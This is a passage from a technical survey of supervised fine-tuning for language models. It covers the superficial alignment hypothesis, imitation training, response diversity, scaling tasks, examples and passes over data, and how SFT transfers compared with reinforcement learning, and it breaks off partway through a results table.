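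A sufficient change can be as simple as their three rules, which gradually raise the probability of ending the response, discourage repeated tokens, and adjust the probabilities of 15 fixed words and symbols. Combining these rules with the probabilities from Llama-2-7B produced a win rate of 24.4 percent, with no training. Dropping any one rule cut the win rate to between 10 and 16 percent.

A model with a 24 percent win rate still loses about three comparisons in four, so broad instruction tuning clearly adds something. Developers of specialist models have more practical use for the finding that narrow training does not reliably keep a model to its task. Hewitt and colleagues advise testing a narrowly trained model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

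### Style without the ability to match

By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

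Imitation training carried ChatGPT's style over to the LLaMA model. For prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81 percent of the time. A second response from ChatGPT used a list 83 percent of the time. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent in the untuned model to 98 percent in the model with the most imitation data.

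Broad imitation did not bring a matching improvement in ability. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it lowered the 7B model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of this drop may come from the grading, which requires an exact match. Scores on general knowledge and coding tests did not improve either. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

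All of this fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. The same study also trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, and the scores rose to 22 and 27. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning as a way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. That could explain the gain, but the training may also have taught the models some new facts. Either way, fine-tuning on examples similar to the test questions changed more than the models' style.

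Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the maths version solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, using the LIMA study's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4 percent of the time and the maths version's 0.24 percent. Such a preference test can miss a threefold difference in accuracy, which weakens the original case for the hypothesis.

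Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. They conclude that the hypothesis describes style well but oversimplifies reasoning. Their data cannot show whether the extra examples taught new reasoning skills or made the model use existing ones more reliably.

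The claim about knowledge is also too strong. The team wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's training cutoff, then fine-tuned the model on the events. Each event also had a follow-up question that needed one more step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. Fine-tuning raised the base model's score on the follow-up questions from 12 to 37 percent, and raised the score of a version trained first on multi-step questions from 27 to 55 percent. Models can therefore learn new facts from fine-tuning and use them, though Gekhman and colleagues showed that this can damage their existing knowledge.

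### Less varied responses

If instruction tuning selects one style of response, the model should respond less often in other styles. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the variety of responses from six models before and after SFT on Alpaca. They sampled several responses to each prompt and computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses overlap in words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less variety.

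| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Short prompts, before | Short prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

Overlap roughly doubled on stories for five of the six models, and rose on short prompts for all six. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, probably because its developers had already post-trained it. Even before this SFT, it repeatedly started writing a chain of thought.

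Responses became less varied after SFT, but their quality improved. On stories, for instance, a language model graded Mistral's responses at 3.9 out of 5 before SFT and 4.8 after. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably just rambling.

Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest two causes for the rest. The model favours the most common patterns in a small dataset over rare ones, and it forgets some of the range it had from pretraining. The standard loss encourages both because it keeps pushing the demonstrated token's probability towards 1.

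They designed an alternative loss, TOFU, to counter both causes. It sharpens the model's probabilities, so that the push on a token's logit fades before the token's real probability gets close to 1. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.8 and the only other candidate has 0.2. Squaring both and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the token 0.94, so the push shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06. The loss also gives relatively more weight to demonstrated tokens that the model still predicts poorly.

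With TOFU, Mistral's overlap on short prompts was 21.2 instead of 44.5, and its quality grade was 4.0 instead of 4.2. Much of the lost variety was therefore avoidable with only a small drop in quality. These results are weaker evidence for the two proposed causes, because any training loss that leaves a model less certain would tend to make its responses more varied.

Variety also matters when a model makes several attempts at a hard problem. On difficult maths questions, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B found at least one correct solution for 38.6 percent of problems after training with TOFU and 30.9 percent after standard SFT. The model trained with standard SFT was less likely to find an unusual solution that worked, although its average success rate per attempt was about the same, at 15.1 percent compared with 14.7 percent for TOFU.

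### The version of the hypothesis that survives

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which the LIMA study did not define precisely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a change as superficial if it can be achieved by adjusting only the base model's output layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. By this test, improvements in safety and toxicity are largely superficial, but improvements in maths and truthfulness are not.

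Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out the output layer. They ask instead how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

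$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, all of which count towards its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, whose length gives an upper limit on the complexity.

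One of these programs, only 4,358 bits long (about 545 bytes), was enough for the base version of Olmo 3 32B to solve 72.2 percent of GSM8K problems. The team used a checkpoint from the first stage of base training, before Ettinger and colleagues had added instruction data. Reaching 78.4 percent took a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer ones barely improved on that. This helps reconcile the LIMA results with those of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a little information can bring most of the improvement, while the last few points take far more information.

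Complete post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from more than about one kilobyte. Post-training can also raise the best score, which went from 58.4 to 82.8 percent for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. Both models' post-training included GSM8K training data, which may explain some of these gains.

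Program length measures information but not computing time. A short program can contain a few examples and train on them for many steps. The researchers also use the model to compress the examples, so text the model already predicts well takes up very little space. A small number of bits therefore does not mean that the training was brief or changed little inside the model.

A weaker form of the hypothesis still holds. Pretraining supplies most of the information a model needs for many tasks, and a small amount of well-chosen data can make it usable. The results on maths and new facts conflict with the stronger claims that fine-tuning teaches only style and that a thousand examples are enough for any ability.

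## What more tasks, more examples and more passes over the data do

"More data" in supervised fine-tuning can mean more tasks, more examples of each task, more phrasings of each task's instruction, or more passes over the same examples. These affect a model in different ways, and experiments often change two of them at once. For example, if a developer doubles the number of tasks but trains for the same time, the model trains on each old task about half as often, so a change in its scores could come from the new tasks or from less training on the old ones.

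### More tasks

Google's FLAN was an early test of whether training on many tasks helps a model with other tasks (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*). The researchers started with a language model of 137 billion parameters and 62 labelled datasets. They took up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and wrote ten templates for it. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Before testing on a cluster, they trained a separate model without data from it. For tests of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they also left out the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

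FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. But it beat its own base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, probably because those tests amount to finishing a sentence, which pretraining already teaches.

Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and trained models on between one and seven others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. The researchers added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more datasets from that of more types of task. Models trained on the same data without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, did much worse on unseen tasks than models trained with instructions.

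Instruction tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but hurt models of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Later results don't support a fixed size threshold. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving on unseen tasks as they added hundreds more training tasks. Their models belonged to Google's T5 family, which has a different design, so the earlier harm may have depended on the model or the training recipe as well as on size.

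In 2022 Google expanded the collection to 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets and fine-tuned PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on it to produce Flan-PaLM. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), Flan-PaLM outperformed PaLM by 9.4 percent on average. This comparison shows the effect of the whole collection but not where adding tasks stopped helping.

Longpre and colleagues looked for that point by training T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of the same collection, from 8 tasks up to the full set. Every subset included the tasks used for in-domain tests. In-domain scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, which was not in the collection, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 800 tasks to 1,600 would add about as many points as going from 8 to 16. Only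 the smallest model got its best MMLU score with less than the full set.

Extra tasks can therefore help transfer after they have stopped helping with the tasks already in training, but the number of tasks alone is a poor predictor of transfer. Longpre and colleagues also trained the same three-billion-parameter model on several published collections. It scored 35.6 on MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 1,600 tasks, 41.4 after training on the original FLAN data, which has 62, and 50.3 after training on the full 2022 collection. The collections use different templates and count tasks differently, but the difference in counting is unlikely to explain why the model scored lower with about 25 times as many tasks.

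Some of the useful variety came from reusing old examples. A dataset of questions and answers can also train a model to write a question for a given answer, which creates a new task without new annotation. When Longpre and colleagues removed these inverted tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8. Training on prompts with worked examples also helped, even when the test prompts had none. Removing those prompts from training lowered the MMLU score to 47.3. More phrasings of the same task can also improve performance, according to earlier work that Longpre and colleagues cite.

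### More examples of one task

A developer who wants a translation system has one task and needs to know how many examples to buy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, with datasets from a few thousand examples to many millions. They found that one formula described the results well:

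$$\hat{L}(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the predicted loss on test examples of the trained task, and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $X$ is one other quantity, such as the number of model parameters or the amount of pretraining data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the loss falls as $X$ and $D$ grow. $A$ sets the overall scale, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $X$ and $D$ become. All four constants are fitted to experiments, and they differ between tasks and training methods.

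For full fine-tuning on English–German translation, with $X$ as model size, the fitted values are $A = 120{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.52$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $E = 0.75$. For a model with one billion parameters and a dataset of one million sentence pairs, $X^{\alpha}$ is about 47,900 and $D^{\beta}$ is about 7.94, so the first term is 0.316 and the predicted loss is about 1.07. Doubling the data multiplies the first term by $2^{-0.15}$, or 0.90, reducing it to 0.284 and the predicted loss to about 1.03.

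Each doubling of the data thus removes about 10 percent of the loss that training can still remove. Removing half of it would take about 100 times as much data. Doubling the size of the model removes 30 percent, as much as an 11-fold increase in data. The formula multiplies the two effects, so a larger model, which has less removable loss to begin with, gains less in absolute terms from each doubling of the data.

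With LoRA, $\beta$ for the same task is 0.081, so doubling the data removes only about 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA or a similar method when there are a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning when there are millions. The crossover point varied so much between tasks that they could not give a general figure.

The formula has been tested on only two kinds of task, and its predictions were poor for some models with 16 billion parameters. It also predicts only the loss on the trained task. Zhang and colleagues separately tested how well fine-tuned models could learn from one or five worked examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning usually weakened this broader ability, and adding data often weakened it further, while LoRA preserved most of it. A falling loss on the trained task is therefore not evidence that a model has kept its generality.

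### Mixing maths, code and chat

Most assistants need several skills, which improve at different rates. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on worked maths solutions, programming exercises and ShareGPT, a collection of about 86,000 chatbot conversations. They varied the amount of data from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it, always making three passes over the data.

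Maths scores kept rising with more data. Conversational quality rose quickly up to about 1,000 examples and slowly after that, which fits LIMA's finding that 16 times as many examples did not improve helpfulness. Code scores rose steadily only in the largest model and were erratic in the other two. Dong and colleagues suggest that the training exercises differed from the test problems, and that only the largest model could learn what the two had in common.

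The researchers then mixed the three datasets. With small amounts of data, the mixture generally beat training on one skill alone, and larger models gained more from it. With the full datasets, the skills mostly got in each other's way:

| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, mixed | Code, alone | Code, mixed | Chat, alone | Chat, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 49.1 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 5.88 | 5.76 |
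| LLaMA 13B | 51.4 | 50.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 6.13 | 5.73 |
| LLaMA 33B | 57.9 | 56.7 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 6.63 | 6.07 |

The maths and code columns give the percentage of problems solved, and GPT-4 graded chat out of ten. Maths scores were only slightly lower with the mixture. Code is harder to judge because the test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems. The 13B model's gain is about four problems and could be chance, but the 33B model's loss is about 13.

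Skills could conflict in training because other skills make up too large a share of the data, or because there is a lot of data for them. Dong and colleagues varied the proportions and found little effect on maths or chat. Code scores fluctuated, which they attributed to the programming conversations in ShareGPT, which look different from the programming exercises. The conflict eased when they removed the code and maths conversations from ShareGPT. So it seems to come less from unrelated skills than from two sources that teach a similar skill in different ways.

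The order of training also matters. When Dong and colleagues trained the 33B model on code and maths together and then on chat, it kept its chat score better but solved only 44.2 percent of the maths problems. Adding 1/256 of the code and maths data to the chat stage evidently prevented most of the forgetting. The model then solved 56.4 percent of the problems, close to the maths specialist's 57.9 percent, and its chat score was 6.73, slightly above that of the model trained on chat alone.

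### More passes over the same examples

Developers usually make only a few passes over a large SFT dataset. Olmo 3's developers, for example, made two passes over more than two million examples. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether more passes would be a good idea.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Most used Qwen3 language models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The team connected each language model to an existing, frozen model of biological data and trained the connection.

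Each task had an out-of-domain test that included some biology absent from training. The DNA task was to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease, and its test used new molecular networks. The RNA task was to choose a drug target for a disease, and its test used a held-out form of liver cancer. The protein task was to predict what a protein does, and its test used two held-out species.

The researchers first trained on a fixed dataset for between 1 and 32 passes. On the DNA task, the smaller model's in-domain accuracy rose from about 68 percent after one pass to 90 percent after 16. Its out-of-domain accuracy peaked at around 73 percent after two to four passes and fell back to about 68 percent after 32. The larger model and the protein models followed the same pattern. In the RNA experiments, out-of-domain accuracy fell by as much as 18 points from its peak.

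They then made a single pass over the protein data and varied the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000. The score is F-max, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed functions against wrongly predicted ones. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.17 to 0.23 in-domain and from 0.11 to 0.22 out of domain. For the larger one, the out-of-domain score rose from about 0.24 to 0.30. Most of the improvement came from the first half of the data, but neither score fell. Fesser and colleagues conclude that adding data is more reliable than adding passes.

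Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached the opposite conclusion for long chains of thought. They trained three base models on examples from the Olmo 3 data, in which the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. In the main comparison, they gave every model 51,200 updates of one example each, using either 51,200 different examples once or a smaller set many times. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

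| Passes | Different examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo 3 did more than twice as well with 400 examples repeated 128 times as with 51,200 examples seen once. The learning rate doesn't explain this, because the researchers used the rate that worked best for a single pass in every run. Repetition also caused less forgetting. Olmo 3's MMLU score fell less after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

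The models trained on repeated data showed the usual signs of severe overfitting. After 32 passes they predicted every token correctly in a sample of their training responses, and for Olmo 3 the loss on held-out examples rose even as benchmark accuracy improved. Anyone choosing among these models by held-out loss, the quantity in Zhang and colleagues' formula, would have picked one of the worst. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest watching accuracy on the training tokens instead and stopping when it reaches 100 percent. That would be too late for Qwen3-4B, which did best after 8 passes, when its accuracy on those tokens was 96 percent.

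Much of the benefit came from learning to finish. The researchers cut off each response at 30,000 tokens, and a response with no final answer counted as wrong. They broke down Olmo 3's 792 responses to GPQA questions as follows:

| Passes | Finished responses | Correct responses | Correct, as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

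The number of correct responses tripled, but the share of finished responses that were correct hardly changed. (The totals are somewhat higher than in the paper's main results, which put accuracy after 16 passes at 34 percent instead of 40.) Reasoning may still have improved, because the model trained for one pass may have finished mainly the easier questions, and a similar success rate on nearly all the questions would then be an improvement. Still, a large part of the gap between 17 and 39 percent comes from the model learning to end its responses, which a developer might be able to teach with fewer resources.

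Other results suggest that repetition mainly taught the form of a long solution. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on maths solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and it did about as well as it did when trained on correct ones. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024 with the wrong solutions and 37.3 percent with the correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made up for their errors.

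### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies held different things constant. Kopiczko and colleagues gave every model in a comparison the same number of updates, so they compared repeating old examples with using new ones for a fixed amount of training. Fesser and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the data, although they described their data experiment as having fixed compute. A model that saw 20,000 examples once therefore had five times as much training as one that saw 4,000 once.

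This also means that their protein experiments cover different lengths of training. The test of more data stops at one pass over 20,000 examples, and the test of more passes starts there and continues to 32 passes, or 640,000 examples counting repeats. The models might also have declined out of domain if they had seen 640,000 different examples. The study shows that many passes can do harm, but not that equally long training on new data would have avoided it.

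Part of Kopiczko and colleagues' work resembles the biology design, and its results are compatible with the biology results. They generated maths solutions with two Qwen3 models and trained for 16 passes on either 400 or 1,600 of them. With solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model, the larger set raised average accuracy from 26.1 to 35.5 percent. With solutions from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy was almost the same for both sets, at 20.6 and 20.8 percent. New examples still helped if they were good enough and training repeated them often enough.

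The tests also differ. Base models such as Olmo 3 have already seen a lot of mathematics and science, and Kopiczko and colleagues think that repetition may draw out abilities the models already have. The biology models had to learn to use a new kind of input and then apply what they learned to unfamiliar diseases, species and molecular networks. Fesser and colleagues argue that new maths problems usually share the structure of the old ones, while a new disease may work by a different mechanism. If so, memorising the training examples would do more harm in biology.

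Even so, both studies found a limit to the benefit of more passes. The DNA models did best out of domain after two to four passes, Qwen3-4B did best after eight and Qwen3-8B after sixteen, while Olmo 3 levelled off. The right number of passes depends on the model and the data, and a developer can find it only with a test that resembles the intended use.

Fesser and colleagues divided eight passes over biology data between SFT and RL. One to three passes of SFT followed by RL usually gave the best out-of-domain accuracy. On the DNA task, a model based on Google's Gemma 4 reached about 78 percent with one of these schedules and 68 percent with SFT alone. The mixed schedules also used more computing, because an RL pass takes more than an SFT pass.

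### Examples that remain unlearned

Even after the training loss has levelled off, a model can fail on some of the examples it trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, measured this on ten datasets. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the right option among plausible wrong ones, and asked the fine-tuned model each question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model got it wrong all five times. On average, 15.3 percent of the examples were unlearned.

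That figure depends heavily on the test. A model that guessed at random among four options would miss all five times for about 24 percent of questions, so luck may have decided whether some examples counted as unlearned. The models had also learned to write responses, not to pick them from a list, so a model might be able to reproduce a response and still choose the wrong letter. Kopiczko and colleagues' models, after all, could predict every token of their sampled training responses after seeing them 32 times.

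Xue and colleagues identify five causes and tested a remedy for each, mostly on Qwen and LLaMA models:

| Why an example stays unlearned | Remedy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge that the example relies on | More pretraining, on a mix of general text and documents about the missing facts | 9.4 to 14.1% |
| The base model is confident in a different answer | More pretraining on reliable sources about the disputed facts | 1.6 to 2.8 points |
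| Similar examples have contradictory answers | Remove wrong examples and keep the remaining conflicts in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 points |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat subsets whose scores drop | 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Rare or complex patterns get too little training | Add passes until validation results stop improving | 1.8 to 1.9 points |

The remedies target different causes, but their gains are in overall accuracy on different tests, so they don't show how many of the unlearned examples each cause accounts for. The large gain from further pretraining also reflects added information, since the researchers searched Wikidata and Google and queried an OpenAI model for material on the facts the base model had missed.

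Extra passes did little to help the model learn examples that relied on knowledge it lacked. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on new facts suggest that training until the model learns such examples can be worse than leaving them out. When a developer finds examples the model hasn't learned, it is useful to check next whether the base model knew the underlying facts, because more training is reasonable only if it did.

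## Whether skills learned from examples carry over to other domains

Developers may hope that training a model on examples from one domain, such as worked maths solutions, will also improve it in others, such as coding or science. An influential paper from early 2025 argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rarely does this because the model memorises the examples it imitates, whereas reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own successful attempts, teaches skills that carry over. Later experiments reproduced the weak transfer from SFT but also found conditions under which skills learned through SFT transfer well.

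### A card game and a navigation task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that takes both images and text. One task is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four playing cards, using each once, into an equation that equals 24. The other is a navigation task in which the model follows directions through real streets and picks an action at each point. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

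The out-of-domain tests changed the rules. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand had at least one of them. The navigation model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

The team first used SFT to teach the model the right answer format. From that checkpoint, they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute. The table shows the percentage of hands solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

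| Test under changed rules | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Other tests kept the rules the same but changed the images. When the model was trained on cards with black suits and tested on red ones, RL raised its score from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it from 23.6 to 13.7 percent. Models trained on routes in New York were tested on 18 routes in nine cities. The RL model completed 14 and the SFT model 2, compared with 3 for the starting checkpoint.

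The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is partly forgetting, since the starting checkpoint could already use relative directions. It may also overstate the loss. Routes usually begin with a turn, and an attempt ends after two failed tries, so a model that still answers "north" when the test accepts only "left" or "right" would fail almost immediately, even if north was the correct direction.

Face cards always counted as 10 in training, so under SFT a model that ignored the stated rule could predict the answers as well as one that followed it. Ignoring the rule didn't reduce the RL rewards either, so this cannot explain why RL did better. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. RL uses some of its compute to generate responses, so by the paper's formula, SFT trained on about three times as many tokens as RL with the same compute in the card game.

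The setup also helped RL. The SFT examples were single expert answers that listed the cards, their values and an equation, without working. In RL, the model could try a hand up to five times and got a message from an automatic checker after each attempt. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL improved the text card score under the changed rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed ten. They also tried SFT on transcripts that included wrong attempts and the checker's messages, but performance under the changed rule still fell.

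In the image version of the card game, SFT had trouble even with the rule it trained on. No run scored above 30 percent at any of the learning rates tried, so poor transfer in that case is weak evidence of memorisation.

RL also depended on SFT in these experiments. Without an initial round of SFT, the base model wrote long, unstructured responses that received no useful rewards, and every RL run failed. RL also could not fix a checkpoint that had already overfitted badly to the training rule.

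### Training on maths alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* looks at transfer between subjects. The researchers evaluated more than 20 models trained for reasoning, and measured transfer to a group of tests $g$ with an index:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the average relative gain over the starting model. A model that improves by 50 percent on maths and 10 percent on other reasoning tests has an index of 20 for those other tests. A negative index means the model improved at maths but got worse at the other tests.

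Eight of the nine SFT models in the main comparison had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, such as coding and science. All nine had a negative index for "non-reasoning" tests, which cover instruction following, conversation and factual judgement. Of six RL models, all had a positive index for other reasoning tasks and five had a positive index for non-reasoning tests.

This comparison is hard to interpret because seven of the nine SFT models started as instruction-tuned assistants, while all the RL models started as base models, which had less ability to lose. For instance, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on the instruction-following test IFEval after SFT, while SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4 after RL, so the two models finished with nearly the same score.

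A controlled experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, using either SFT or RL. For SFT, they used only responses with correct answers from the larger Qwen3-32B and trained for one and a half passes over the data. For RL, they rewarded the model's own correct answers.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
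| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Nearly all of SFT's apparent gain on other reasoning tasks comes from one planning test. On its multiple-choice questions, the base model scored 10.7, probably below chance, and the SFT model scored 68.6. Much of that rise may come from giving answers in the expected format. Without this test, the average would be 36.6 before training, 37.5 after SFT and 46.2 after RL. SFT lowered the coding score from 29.7 to 21.9.

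The drop on non-reasoning tests has more than one possible cause. One is that the SFT model reasons at length without completing the task. When the researchers requested a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the RL model wrote one, but the SFT model went over the instructions for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. Grading may also account for some of the drop. In the same evaluation, Qwen's official assistant version of the 14B model scored 90.5 on IFEval when it answered directly and 42.9 when it wrote a chain of thought first, close to the SFT model's 42.3. The grading software may have treated the reasoning as part of the answer, but that can't explain the whole drop, because a model trained on responses without a chain of thought scored only 41.4.

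RL also changed the model's predictions much less. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on the responses without a chain of thought.

### Longer training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the weak transfer and then trained for longer. They trained the same base model on 20,480 maths problems with long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, all ending in a correct answer. After one pass through the data, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 14.7 to 44.3 percent, but coding improved only from 37.5 to 42.2 percent and the IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3.

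In the main experiments they made eight passes. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Passes | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science (GPQA) | IFEval | Tokens per coding response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
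| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

Scores outside maths fell sharply at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Instruction following took the longest to recover and was still below its starting point after two passes through the training data. A developer who stopped after one pass would have seen good results in maths and little transfer, much like the results the 2025 study reported after one and a half passes.

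Ren and colleagues think the model first copies the length of the demonstrations and only later learns to use the reasoning in them. In one example from early in training, the model reached an equation it could not solve, noted this repeatedly and ran out of tokens. At the end of training, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by checking with a second method and corrected it.

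Much of the early dip probably occurred because the model didn't finish its responses. After a quarter of a pass through the training data, its average IFEval response was 28,300 tokens long, close to the limit of 32,768. This fits Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that repetition helps models learn to end their responses. Unfinished responses do not explain why the final coding score was 17 points above the base model's, since the base model's responses were already short.

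The number of updates doesn't explain the recovery either. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 51.7 percent on coding and 59.9 percent on science, while one pass over 20,000 gave 45.4 and 46.8 percent. Eight passes over all 20,480 examples, with more examples per update, scored higher still, so having more distinct examples also helped.

Training for too long can still reduce accuracy. At twice the original learning rate, held constant, coding accuracy peaked at 51.3 percent after four passes through the data and fell to 30.9 percent after sixteen, and AIME accuracy fell from 56.7 to 37.0 percent. Sixteen passes caused no such drop when the learning rate started at its original value and was gradually lowered.

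### Solutions worth imitating

To see how much the training data matters, Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same maths questions. The first had full chains of thought, the second had only the final step-by-step solutions from those responses, and the third had human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. The fourth came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and included long chains of thought. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B after eight passes, with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a test of broad knowledge and reasoning.

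| Training data | AIME 2024 | Coding | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
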